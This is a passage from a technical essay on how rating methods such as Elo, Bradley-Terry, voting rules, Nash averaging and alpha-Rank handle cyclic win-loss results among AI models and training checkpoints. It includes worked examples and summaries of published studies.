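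Playing style may explain the 65%. When GPT-5 mini acted first, it opened with a raise on 98% of hands, while Gemini 3 Pro folded to 44% of its opponents' opening raises. A player who folds that often gives up many small pots to a player who raises almost every hand. Raising that often would lose chips against an opponent who frequently re-raises. Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time when an opponent opened, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini.

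Below GPT-5.2, the published results include three models that almost form a cycle. OpenAI's o3 beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 52% of matches, Opus beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 59%, and Sonnet and o3 split theirs evenly. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, because Sonnet ties o3 and o3 beats Opus, but Sonnet loses to Opus. If Sonnet had won slightly more of its matches against o3, the three would form a full cycle. But over 200 matches, neither 50% nor 52% can be distinguished from a small lead for either side, so this near-cycle is weak evidence of real non-transitivity.

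A cycle through GPT-5 mini is more likely. Seven models beat it by wide margins, and it beat both Gemini models, so there is a cycle if either Gemini model beat any of those seven. The win rates that the researchers discuss don't show whether either did. If neither did, the Gemini models would be in the bottom two places by matches won. That seems unlikely for Gemini 3 Flash, which finished with a profit in chips, but it is possible, since Grok 4 came third by chips with a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

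Neither possible cycle affects which model is best, because GPT-5.2 beat every other model. They would matter for ranking the models in the middle.

### Cycles at middling skill

Czarnecki and colleagues proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that cycles are most common among players of middling skill. If height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling, a typical game is shaped like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle. Intuitively, very weak players lose to almost everyone, and very strong players have few weaknesses to exploit. Players in between can have different styles that beat one another.

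Czarnecki and colleagues measured the width by sorting competitors into layers. The top layer contains every competitor with any weight in the pool's equilibrium mixture. They then removed that layer, computed a new mixture for the rest, and repeated this until no competitors were left. In the four-checkpoint example, B, C and D form the first layer and A forms the second. A pool with a strict order would have one competitor in each layer. The researchers found the predicted shape in a selection of nine games.

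Li and colleagues analyzed more than 10,000 xiangqi games between humans on an online platform. They found that non-transitivity was concentrated in the middle of the Elo range, and concluded that xiangqi also has the shape of a spinning top.

Noise could produce part of this shape. Most players on a rating site are near the middle, where they have many opponents of almost equal strength, and cycles form by chance mostly among near-equal players. Even if the players were grouped into only ten rating bands, 10,000 games would give each of the 45 pairs of bands an average of about 220 games, well below the 620 needed to establish a 55% win rate. The human games are therefore better evidence that xiangqi has a strong transitive part than that it has real cycles in the middle.

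In *SKATE* (2025), language models set one another programming problems with answers that a computer can check. The resulting comparisons were transitive, which agrees with the Werewolf result, but *SKATE* covers only a handful of models.

### Different models and checkpoints of one run

Most of this evidence compares people, or models from different developers, so it may not apply to checkpoints. The Game Arena models differ greatly in strength, which makes accidental cycles rare. Checkpoints saved close together may be almost equal, particularly late in training when progress slows. A developer who plays 40 games between each pair of late checkpoints should expect to see many cycles, whether or not any are real. The irregular results that Kenton and colleagues found later in their debate training could have arisen this way.

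It is harder to say which group should have more real cycles. Models from different developers have different training data and habits, as the poker results show, whereas checkpoints from one run share most of what they have learned, so they should be less likely to differ in style. But self-play trains each checkpoint to beat a recent opponent, which can create cycles that separately trained models would not have. In the Core War experiment, champions formed more cycles when each faced only the previous champion. In debate, an inconsistent judge can add cycles that extra matches will not remove.

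Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs, so establishing a 55% win rate in every pair would take about 118,000 games. To reduce that number, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest giving more games to close pairings and fewer to lopsided ones. A developer can also start with a small tournament and then test only the cycles that would affect the choice of checkpoint. These tests should use new games because, among the 1,140 possible groups of three, those that look most cyclic in the first tournament probably look that way partly by luck.

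Cycles are easier to tell from noise among checkpoints than among unrelated models because checkpoints come in order. Neighbouring checkpoints usually play alike, so a real cycle should appear across whole blocks of them, while noise affects scattered pairs. In Hernandez and colleagues' PSRO run, for example, a block of late checkpoints lost to a block of earlier ones. With 30 games per pairing, a true 60% win rate could be told from an even match less than a third of the time, but the pattern covers more than 400 pairs and 13,000 games, too many for luck in individual matches to explain.

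## What does an Elo rating report when there is a cycle?

Elo gives each checkpoint a single number, so a developer who rates B, C and D gets a ranking even after playing enough matches to confirm that the cycle is real. Which checkpoint ranks first depends on what else is in the pool and how often each pair plays.

### How match results become ratings

If two competitors have ratings r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the first beats the second is

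p = 1/(1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 70 points raises the leader's expected score to 60%, a lead of 147 to 70%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model's rating to zero in their chess ratings.

There are two common ways to find the ratings. *Online Elo* updates them after every game. The first player's rating changes by K(S − p), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the second player's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. K sets the step size. With K = 32, a player who beats an equal gains 16 points, while a player with a 400-point lead gains 3 for a win and loses 29 for a loss.

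A *Bradley-Terry fit* finds the ratings that make the whole record of games most probable, regardless of the order of the games. It does this by maximising the sum of w ln p over all ordered pairs of competitors, where w is the number of times the first beat the second and p is the predicted chance of that result.

At the best fit, every competitor's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In a balanced round robin, where every pair plays equally often, the ratings therefore rank competitors by total wins. A competitor with a higher rating than another is predicted to do better against every shared opponent and to win their own match, so its predicted total is higher, and so is its actual total. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves a similar result for opponents drawn uniformly at random.

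In a balanced round robin, a developer who only wants the order of the checkpoints could count wins. Elo ratings also estimate how far apart the checkpoints are.

### The same three checkpoints in different pools

The table gives results for B, C and D in three balanced round robins. Each cell shows the checkpoint's average win rate, followed by its fitted rating relative to C.

| Pool | B | C | D |
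|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and D | 55%, +23 | 50%, 0 | 45%, −23 |
| A, B, C and D | 60%, 0 | 60%, 0 | 61.7%, +10 |
| Three copies of A, plus B, C and D | 64%, −28 | 68%, 0 | 75%, +53 |

B comes first in the smallest pool and last in the largest, and D does the opposite. The results among B, C and D are the same in every pool. D rises because it beats A 95% of the time and the larger pools contain more copies of A.

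The ratings predict results poorly in all three pools. In the smallest, they predict that B beats C 53% of the time (the true figure is 40%), C beats D 53% (40%) and B beats D 57% (70%). The predicted winner is therefore wrong in two of the three matches. Any ranking would get at least one match wrong, but D, C, B would get only one wrong. In the largest pool, the ratings predict that D beats B 61% of the time, but D actually wins 30%.

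Playing more games would narrow the confidence interval around each rating, but the ratings would still settle on the values in the table.

A developer could easily add copies of A by accident, for example by saving checkpoints often early in training, when the model is weak and changes little. Balduzzi and colleagues warn of a similar problem in population-based training, which trains many models at once and replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. If it uses Elo ratings to choose which models to keep, the copies can inflate the rating of any model that beats them. Balduzzi and colleagues designed their alternative, Nash averaging, so that adding copies doesn't change the ratings.

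### Who plays whom

Tripling A's matches against each of the others would give B, C and D the same ratings as adding two more copies of A. The schedule therefore matters as much as the pool, and many evaluations don't use a balanced one. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which ranks speech models by human preference, pairs models with similar ratings because close matches are more informative. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) also favours close pairings. If a developer paired the four checkpoints this way, A would rarely play, and the ratings would move towards the first row of the table, with B on top instead of D, which leads in a balanced round robin.

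The most extreme case is a chain, in which each new checkpoint plays only the one before it. B beats A 70% of the time, which puts it 147 points above A. C beats B and D beats C 60% of the time, which adds about 70 points at each step. With A at zero, the ratings are 147 for B, 218 for C and 288 for D. D's 141-point lead over B implies that D beats B 69% of the time, but D actually wins 30%.

The error grows if training keeps cycling. Suppose the next checkpoint plays exactly like B. It beats D 70% of the time, so the chain puts it 147 points above D, at 435. That is 288 points above B, which predicts an 84% win rate against an opponent that plays identically. Each further cycle would add another 288 points, and a graph of the ratings would appear to show steady progress. A full round robin would give the two identical checkpoints the same rating.

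Choosing one checkpoint as a common opponent doesn't solve the problem either, because the choice determines which checkpoint comes first. If all the matches are against B, C comes first because it is the only checkpoint that beats B. D comes first if they are all against C, and B comes first if they are all against D.

In *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) study what they call the final rating, the set of ratings at which the expected change from the next game is zero. They prove that for fixed win rates and a fixed schedule, there is exactly one final rating, even when there is a cycle, as long as a chain of matches connects every player to every other.

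Their main theorem is that the ratings depend on the schedule whenever the win rates don't fit the Elo formula exactly. The proof uses schedules like the chain, where only one path of matches connects any two players, so the difference between their ratings is the sum of the steps along that path. If the win rates don't fit the formula, some pair of players has two possible paths with different sums, so two schedules give different ratings. Mixing those schedules in different proportions gives infinitely many more sets of ratings.

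This applies when the schedule of matches is fixed. Hamilton and colleagues say their result also helps explain why ratings may fail to settle when the schedule depends on the current ratings, as when an evaluation keeps pairing models with similar ratings.

### The order of the games

Online Elo ratings also depend on the order of the games. Suppose B, C and D start with equal ratings and play one pairing at a time, in blocks long enough for the two players' ratings to settle. Ignoring luck, if B plays C, then C plays D, then D plays B, the final ratings are +82 for B, −18 for C and −65 for D. Starting the same sequence with C against D ranks C first, and starting it with D against B ranks D first, so the same results can make any of the three the best checkpoint.

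Shuffling the games removes this pattern, but the ratings still vary randomly. If two equally strong players play only each other, the difference between their ratings keeps fluctuating however many games they play. The standard deviation of that difference is about 75 points with K = 32 and about 26 with K = 4, the value *MTalk-Bench* uses. A smaller K makes the ratings steadier but slower to respond.

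Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, found this kind of inconsistency when they ranked language models from human preferences. One of their datasets, SLAM, has 2,858 comparisons among 11 models, or about 52 per pair. They computed online Elo rankings over 10,000 random orderings of the comparisons, then repeated this with another 10,000. The two runs produced different rankings. Changing K from 3 to 5 also changed the order of some models. The paper recommends against using online Elo to rank language models.

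These results don't show that cycles caused the instability, since online Elo would also struggle to separate two models of nearly equal strength. SLAM does contain 19 three-model cycles out of 165 possible groups of three, but if coin flips had decided every pairing, the average would be about 41. Some of the 19 are probably due to chance, because there were so few comparisons per pair.

The Bradley-Terry fit doesn't depend on the order of matches, so *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) used it in addition to online Elo. But Daynauth and colleagues found that online Elo predicted held-out results better on a much larger set of comparisons between 57 models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of answers. They attribute this to some models having played far more matches than others.

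### What the ratings leave out

The *Hodge decomposition* generalizes the earlier split, which gave each of B, C and D a rating and left a cycle of 0.133. With all four checkpoints in the pool, the ratings are −0.2375 for A, 0.075 for B, 0.075 for C and 0.0875 for D, and the margins divide as follows.

| Result | Margin | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.20 | 0.3125 | −0.1125 |
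| C against A | 0.30 | 0.3125 | −0.0125 |
| D against A | 0.45 | 0.3250 | 0.1250 |
| C against B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| D against C | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.0875 |
| B against D | 0.20 | −0.0125 | 0.2125 |

B's cyclic parts are −0.1125 against A, −0.10 against C and +0.2125 against D. They add up to zero, as they do for every checkpoint, so they don't affect an average.

The two parts are also orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them match by match and adding up the products gives zero. Their sums of squares therefore add up to the sum of the squared margins, which is 0.3925. The rating part accounts for 0.3013 of this and the cyclic part for 0.0913, or about 23%.

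That percentage doesn't tell a developer whether the best checkpoints form a cycle. For B, C and D alone, the cyclic part is 89% of the squared margins. Adding A to the pool lowers this to 23%, because A's heavy losses are mostly transitive. A long training run with many weak early checkpoints could have a tiny cyclic part overall and still have a cycle among its best checkpoints.

Hamilton and colleagues propose a related measure of non-transitivity. They apply the decomposition to the log odds, the scale on which Elo ratings add. They measure the size of the transitive and cyclic parts by taking the square root of the sum of each matrix's squared entries. They then add one to both sizes and divide the cyclic figure by the transitive one. If this ratio is above 1, they call the game effectively intransitive.

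In tests on simulated rock-paper-scissors players, the measure stayed at or below 1 when the players used only rock and scissors, and rose above 1 when each player favoured a different one of the three moves. In one such case, each player chose its favourite two-thirds of the time, which gives a value of 2.25.

B, C and D score 1.56 on this measure, which makes them effectively intransitive. Adding A lowers the score to 0.67, so the pool counts as mainly transitive even though it still has no Condorcet winner.

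### A poor fit without a cycle

Even without a cycle, the cyclic part can be large enough for Elo to rank players in the wrong order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of games with three players in which the order is clear but Elo can get it wrong. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. X is the Condorcet winner, but in a balanced round robin it wins 55% of its games and Y wins 67.5%, so Elo puts Y first, about 60 points above X. With the same win rates for X, Elo would rank Y above X whenever Y beat Z more than 65% of the time.

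The margins around the circle add up to 0.40, as they do for B, C and D, so the cyclic part is the same size in both groups even though only one has a cycle. The developer has to look at which checkpoint beats which to tell the groups apart.

Elo assumes that results are *additive* as well as transitive. This means that the log-odds of the first player beating the third equal the log-odds of the first beating the second plus the log-odds of the second beating the third. The results among X, Y and Z are transitive but not additive. X could be a cautious checkpoint that beats every opponent by a narrow margin, while Y takes risks that let it beat weak opponents by a much wider one.

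Tang and colleagues tested whether real results fit the Bradley-Terry model, using eight datasets that included chess, Go, tennis and 1.5 million human comparisons between 129 language models. For most datasets, they fitted ratings to half of the games and checked whether adding those ratings improved a second fit to the other half. If Bradley-Terry were correct, the added ratings wouldn't help, because the second fit would already capture everything that ratings can predict. They used a modified test for the language models. They rejected Bradley-Terry for all eight datasets, which shows that Elo's assumptions fail in practice but doesn't show how many of the failures come from cycles.

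They also point out that Elo can rank players in the wrong order under an unbalanced schedule even when results are *strongly* transitive, meaning that a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. With a balanced schedule and enough games, Elo ranks such players correctly.

### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *multidimensional Elo* to keep some of the cyclic part that ordinary Elo discards. In its simplest form, each competitor has a rating and a point in a disc. The method predicts a result by adding the difference in ratings to the two points' score in the disc game. More pairs of coordinates can capture more complicated cycles.

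This works well for B, C and D. We can rate B 26 points above C, and C 26 points above D, and place the three evenly around a circle. With a circle of the right size, the disc term gives C 96 points against B, D 96 against C, and B 96 against D. C's advantage over B is then 96 − 26 = 70 points, which predicts the correct win rate of 60%. D has the same advantage over C, and B's advantage over D is 96 + 51 = 147 points, which predicts 70%.

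Balduzzi and colleagues tried the method on published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. Three of the eight programs formed a cycle. They included a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and a version with a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Result | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
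| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Ordinary Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches, while the extended version got all three right. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the extended model has three numbers for each of the eight programs, or 24 in total, and there are only 28 pairs to fit.

Bertrand and colleagues dropped the separate rating and used only the disc terms. If the results are transitive and a single disc term explains them, each player's two coordinates can be rewritten as a strength and a *consistency*. The stronger player is more likely to win, and the log-odds are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies. X can then have the highest strength but a low consistency, which gives the correct order for X, Y and Z.

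They compared the methods by hiding a fifth of the entries in a range of win-rate matrices and predicting them from the rest. Averaged over all the games, their version predicted better than multidimensional Elo and used fewer numbers. They also fitted their version to games between strong human players. When they kept only pairs with more than 80 games, the results for chess were fully transitive. StarCraft II was less clearly transitive than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair.

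Estimating the extra numbers in a multidimensional Elo rating takes enough data. Tang and colleagues had each method predict the next game from earlier ones and measured the error by log loss, which is 0.693 for always predicting 50%. In StarCraft II, with about 39 games per player, ordinary Elo did better than a multidimensional version, at 0.571 against 0.583. For 27 types of deck in the card game Hearthstone, with about 4,600 games each, the multidimensional version was slightly better, at 0.685 against 0.690. For the language models there was almost no difference (0.661 for both), although each model had about 23,000 comparisons.

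A pool of checkpoints is more like the Hearthstone decks than the StarCraft players. If twenty checkpoints play 620 games per pair, each plays almost 12,000 games, which is enough to estimate any cyclic part. But better predictions don't determine which checkpoint to keep. Multidimensional Elo reproduces every result between B, C and D exactly, yet its rating part ranks B first while the full model correctly predicts that B will lose to C.

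## Which rating methods allow for cycles, and what do they return?

Some rating methods use the record of who beat whom without assuming that the checkpoints have an order. Depending on the method, the result for B, C and D is a three-way tie, a winner that depends on a tiny difference in the data, or a set of probabilities. All of these methods rank A last or leave it out.

Several of these methods come from voting theory, where cycles are an old problem. Most voters can prefer B to D, most D to C, and most C to B, even if every voter has a consistent order. Lanctot and colleagues' framework, *Voting-as-Evaluation*, treats the agents as candidates and each task or game as a voter. A task ranks the agents by their scores on it, and a two-player game produces a ballot with only two names. B's 70% against D then means that 70% of the ballots with both names put B first.

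Each voter supplies only an order, so nobody has to decide how many points in one video game are worth a point in another. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one. In the Game Arena poker matches, for example, this framework would use the share of matches won and ignore the number of chips.

### Voting rules

*Copeland's method* gives each competitor one point for every opponent it beats and half a point for every tie. It therefore ties B, C and D at two points each.

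The top cycle is also B, C and D. It can grow very large, because a single upset can add a weak checkpoint to it. If A had beaten D in 51% of matches instead of 5%, B, C and D would no longer all beat every checkpoint outside their group. The top cycle would then contain all four checkpoints, even though A still lost heavily to B and C.

*Ranked pairs* uses the size of the wins to break the cycle. It goes through the results from the largest margin to the smallest, and accepts each one unless it would complete a circle with results already accepted:

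1. D beats A (95%), C beats A (80%), B beats A (70%) and B beats D (70%). None of these completes a circle, so the method accepts all four.
2. C beats B and D beats C, both with 60%. The method can accept either of these, but not both.

The tie-break decides whether C comes first or third. If it puts C's win over B first, the ranking is C, B, D, A. If it puts D's win over C first, the ranking is B, D, C, A.

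Exact ties are rare in real data, but if the true rates are equal, luck decides which measured rate is larger, and B and C each come first in about half of all tournaments. If C's true win rate against B were 61% and D's against C were 60%, C would be the correct winner under this rule. A developer would need about 30,000 games per pair to establish that one-point difference with the same error rates as in the earlier calculations.

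Two other rules that Lanctot and colleagues test give the same result. The *Schulze method* compares chains of wins by their weakest link. B beats D directly with 70%, while the best chain from D back to B runs through C and has a weakest link of 60%, so B ranks above D. The other two pairs among B, C and D are tied at 60%, which leaves B and C tied for first. The *Kemeny-Young method* looks for the ranking that agrees with the most ballots, and finds the orders C-B-D-A and B-D-C-A equally good. Checking every possible order is impractical in large pools. *Soft Condorcet Optimization*, a 2024 method by Lanctot and others, approximates Kemeny-Young by adjusting numerical ratings until their order contradicts as few comparisons as possible.

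None of these three rules would choose D, which Elo ranks first in a balanced round robin of the four. They resolve the cycle by overruling one of its two weakest results. That makes sense if there is a true order and the weakest result is probably a mistake. But if a developer has played enough matches to confirm all three results, the rules discard a real one.

Voting rules can still be useful for prediction. Lanctot and colleagues compared them with Elo on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest. They used each method to rank the players from 28,049 of the games, then counted how many pairs of players in the other 3,000 games the ranking put in the wrong order. Over 50 random splits, Copeland's method made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo. The 52,958 players averaged only about four games each, so the result is better evidence about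 sparse data than about cycles.

### What copies do to a ranking

Copeland's method is very sensitive to copies. Suppose the developer saves C twice, and the two copies tie with each other. D beats both copies and A, so it has 3 points and is now the sole winner. Each copy of C has 2.5 points, and B has 2. Copying D instead makes B the winner, and copying B makes C the winner, because in each case the winner is the checkpoint that beats the duplicated one.

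*Clone invariance* means that adding duplicates of a checkpoint doesn't change how a method rates the other checkpoints. Without it, the choice of best checkpoint can depend on how often the developer saved, as with the extra copies of A in the Elo example. A developer could remove duplicates by hand, but would first have to know which checkpoints are effectively the same.

Copies can also be used to manipulate a public leaderboard. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Chatbot Arena, where anyone can submit any prompt any number of times. Someone could raise a model's Elo rating by submitting many versions of a prompt the model answers well.

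Unlike Kemeny-Young, ranked pairs and the Schulze method are clone invariant, at least in the sense that copying a candidate can't help or hurt the candidates outside the group of copies.

### Maximal lotteries

A *maximal lottery* gives each candidate a probability instead of breaking the tie. Kreweras proposed it in the 1960s and Fishburn developed it in 1984. It is the equilibrium mixture of a game in which two players each pick a candidate, and the player whose candidate is ahead wins the margin between the two candidates.

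For a cycle of three, the calculation is short. Each checkpoint's weight is proportional to the margin of the match it doesn't play in:

| Checkpoint | Match between the other two | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | D beats C | 0.10 | 25% |
| C | B beats D | 0.20 | 50% |
| D | C beats B | 0.10 | 25% |

This is the equilibrium mixture from the self-play example. B, C and D each break even against it. A loses to it by 0.3125 on average, winning about 19% of matches, so A gets zero weight.

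If we use only who beat whom, all three margins become equal and the lottery gives B, C and D one third each. This version needs less data, because the developer only has to establish which checkpoint wins each matchup. But B beats an equal mixture on average, as it did in the self-play example.

In the version that uses margins, any error in the margins changes the weights. With 210 games per pair, the standard error of each margin is about 0.034. If D's measured margin over C were one standard error too small and the other margins were exact, the weights would be 18% for B, 55% for C and 27% for D.

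Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries to the other voting methods they tested, partly because these lotteries satisfy *population consistency*. This means that if a method picks C from each of two separate batches of matches, it also picks C when the batches are combined. No deterministic voting rule can both satisfy this property and always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. Maximal lotteries do both because they can return probabilities, and they are also clone invariant.

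The researchers propose *iterative maximal lotteries* to turn the probabilities into a full ranking. The method sorts competitors into levels in almost the same way that Czarnecki and colleagues sorted them into layers. A competitor's score is the number of levels below its own plus its probability within its level. C scores 1.50, B and D score 1.25 each, and A, alone on the bottom level, scores 1.00.

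Lanctot and colleagues tried this on results from AgentBench, which tested 25 language models in 2023 on eight tasks such as operating a database and shopping on the web. The first six levels contained one model each, starting with GPT-4, so each of those models beat every lower-ranked model on more tasks than it lost. The seventh level contained more than one model, with probabilities of 0.56 for ChatGLM and 0.43 for Google's text-bison.

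Two competitors can also share a level because they tie. In a test on 54 Atari video games, the learning methods A3C and Dueling DQN each beat the other on the same number of games. They shared the fourth level, with probabilities of 0.98 for A3C and 0.02 for Dueling DQN. Any other split between the two would have been an equally valid maximal lottery, so the gap doesn't mean that A3C is better.

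### Nash averaging

*Nash averaging*, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, starts from almost the same mixture but scores each competitor by its average result against the mixture, rather than by its share of it. B, C and D all break even, so they tie for first, and A comes last.

The original version uses the log-odds of winning instead of the margin, which changes the mixture slightly, to 24.5% B, 51% C and 24.5% D, and the three still tie. Log-odds are infinite if one side wins every game, and D would win all 40 games against A about 13% of the time, so in practice the developer needs some way to limit extreme results. When several mixtures are possible, the method takes the most evenly spread one, so two tied competitors would get half each and the problem with A3C and Dueling DQN wouldn't arise.

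The difference between the two readings matters because a larger share of the mixture doesn't mean a stronger checkpoint. Suppose B improved and beat D 90% of the time instead of 70%, with everything else unchanged. B's share would fall from 25% to 17%, and C's would rise from 50% to 67%, because the mixture needs more of C to counter B. Using the shares as scores would therefore lower B's score for improving. Under Nash averaging, all three would still tie.

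Nash averaging is clone invariant. A has no weight in the mixture, so extra copies of A can't affect anyone's score. A copy of C would split C's weight, leaving each copy with a quarter of the mixture, and B and D would keep their scores. Balduzzi and colleagues show the same thing with three agents in a cycle, each beating the next 99% of the time. After one agent is copied, the plain average puts one of the other two ahead, while Nash averaging still gives a tie.

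The tie can disappear suddenly. The table shows each checkpoint's average win rate against the mixture when C wins slightly more or less than half its matches against B.

| C's win rate against B | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 23% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 49% | 30% | 50% | 49% | 30% |

In the second row B is the Condorcet winner, so the mixture is all B and each checkpoint's score depends only on its results against B. B beats both A and D 70% of the time, so A and D get the same score, although D beats A in 95% of their matches. A developer would need more than 15,000 games between B and C to tell whether C really wins 51%.

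Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that such jumps happen, and they prove a weaker guarantee that a mixture computed from slightly wrong data can lose only slightly. If C's true rate were 49% and the developer used the mixture computed for 51%, B would beat it by a margin of only 0.013. Small errors in the data therefore do little harm if the developer plays the mixture, but they can badly mislead a developer who reads a ranking from it.

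The scores also don't measure performance against opponents outside the pool. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024) surveys the practice of building a game from simulated matches and then solving it. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald stress that such a game is a model. It usually covers only some of the possible strategies, and its payoffs contain sampling error.

### Should repeated tasks count?

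Balduzzi and colleagues wanted evaluations to ignore repeated tasks as well as repeated checkpoints, since a benchmark can favour an agent by including many tasks that test the same skill. To rate agents on tasks, they set up a game in which one player chooses agents and the other chooses the tasks that are hardest for those agents. Each agent's score is its average on the chosen mixture of tasks.

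"Re-evaluating Evaluation" applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari games. Human players tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that the programs had seemed better than humans overall only because the benchmark had too many games that suited the programs.

Lanctot and colleagues object that if repeated tasks make no difference, a developer cannot give some tasks more weight than others. Suppose a developer tests debaters on 900 mathematics questions and 100 history questions because most users will ask about mathematics. That proportion has no effect under Nash averaging, which calculates its own weights and gives the most weight to the questions that the strongest debaters struggle with.

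Nash averaging's result can depend on very little of the data. With eight Atari agents, it put all the weight on four of the 54 games and returned a four-way tie for first. One of the tied agents was Rainbow, the Condorcet winner, which all nine voting methods ranked first. When a human and a player that moved at random were added, Nash averaging again put all the weight on four games, but only one was the same. On AgentBench, it put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task where GPT-4 didn't come first, and GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

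Their own framework therefore counts copies of tasks, but ignores copies of agents if the developer chooses a suitable voting rule. The dispute is about whether the number of similar tasks in a benchmark is informative. Ignoring the proportions discards information if the developer chose them deliberately, but they are mostly noise if the tasks accumulated by accident or anyone could add them. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to disagree with its weights.

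The same objection applies when ratings are based on opponents instead of tasks. If Nash averaging were used to compare critics, it would give the most weight to the generators that are hardest to argue against, even if the developer plans to use the critic with an ordinary generator.

### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) models a population that keeps changing which checkpoint it uses, rather than looking for an equilibrium. It scores each checkpoint by the share of time the population spends on it.

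Suppose there are 50 players in the population and all of them use D. One player switches to B at random. Players then compare results in pairs, and each may copy the other, with a higher chance of copying the more successful one. New switches are so rare that B has either spread to everyone or died out before the next one happens. The chance that B takes over is

(1 − e^(−αd))/(1 − e^(−mαd)),

where m is the number of players and d is the newcomer's win rate against the current checkpoint minus the current checkpoint's win rate against it. For B against D, d is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The number α sets how strongly players favour success. With α = 1, B has a 33% chance of displacing D, while C has an 18% chance of displacing B and D has an 18% chance of displacing C. The chance of a takeover in the opposite direction is about one in 100,000 or less.

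These chances form a *Markov chain*, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. In the long run, the population spends 39% of its time on B, 39% on C, 22% on D and almost none on A. Among B, C and D, D has the smallest share because its loss to B is the heaviest, which makes it the easiest to displace.

Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. A newcomer that wins more than half of its matches is then almost certain to take over, whatever the margin, so B, C and D get one third each. In their example of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, the equilibrium mixture is 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank again gives each move one third.

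With a high α, the process is like an endless series of promotion gates. Each new challenger is a random checkpoint from the pool and replaces the champion if it wins more than half of their matches. Each checkpoint's score is the share of time it is champion.

α-Rank isn't clone invariant. If the pool contains two copies of C, a champion B faces two challengers that can beat it, so B loses its place sooner. D can displace either copy. The long-run shares are 20% for B, 20% for each copy of C and 40% for D, so D comes first, as it does under Copeland's method.

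When α is high, α-Rank can also give too much weight to small upsets. If A had beaten D in 51% of matches, α-Rank would give A a 10% share, although A's weight in the equilibrium mixture would still be zero.

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to 56 checkpoints from AlphaZero's chess training, using the win rate between every pair. The last checkpoint, from 99.4% of the way through training, came first with a score of 0.39. The checkpoint from 93.9% came second with 0.22. A checkpoint from 86.4% came fifth, ahead of later ones from 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%.

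If the last AlphaZero checkpoint had beaten all the others, it would have received almost the entire score. When the researchers ranked seven versions of AlphaGo, the full version beat the rest and received the entire score. That pool didn't include Zen, the program that completed the cycle in the earlier Go example. The last AlphaZero checkpoint's score of 0.39 therefore implies that at least one other checkpoint beat or tied it in the measured results. This isn't strong evidence of a real cycle, because late checkpoints are often almost equal and α-Rank treats a narrow lead like a large one. The scores may also depend on how closely together DeepMind saved the checkpoints.

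The researchers also recomputed the scores as each new checkpoint joined the pool, and compared them with the equilibrium mixture that Nash averaging uses. Both methods put most of the weight on the latest checkpoints. But the weights of some older checkpoints fell to zero and later rose again, some more than once. A developer who deletes a checkpoint when its weight reaches zero could therefore lose one that would matter again later.

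One argument for α-Rank is that equilibria are hard to compute in games with many players or where the players' interests aren't strictly opposed, and such games may have several equilibria with no obvious way to choose between them. α-Rank always gives a single answer, and the computation it needs grows only moderately with the number of strategy combinations. This advantage is small for ordinary matches between two checkpoints, where standard software can find an equilibrium quickly.

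α-Rank also works when the players have different roles. The population then consists of a group of generators and a group of critics, and each state is a pair. With the two generators and two critics from the earlier table, the population keeps going round in a circle and spends a quarter of its time on each of the four pairs.

### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues designed deviation ratings to extend clone invariance to games with any number of players, including games where one player's gain isn't another's loss. The ratings use a looser kind of equilibrium, called a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. It can be pictured as a referee drawing a combination of choices for all the players at random, from probabilities that everyone knows. Before the draw, each player can agree to follow the referee or commit to one fixed choice. The probabilities are an equilibrium if no player does better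 on average by committing to a fixed choice than by following the referee.

A choice's rating is the average gain from committing to it, which can't be above zero at an equilibrium. There are usually many equilibria, so the method narrows them down in rounds. The first round makes the largest gain as small as possible and fixes the ratings of the choices that reach it. Later rounds do the same for the remaining choices until all have a rating. Each round is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

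In a two-player game with strictly opposed interests, deviation ratings match Nash averaging apart from a constant. With margins as payoffs, B, C and D get 0 and A gets −0.31. Deviation ratings add something new only when there are more than two players or when the players' interests aren't strictly opposed.

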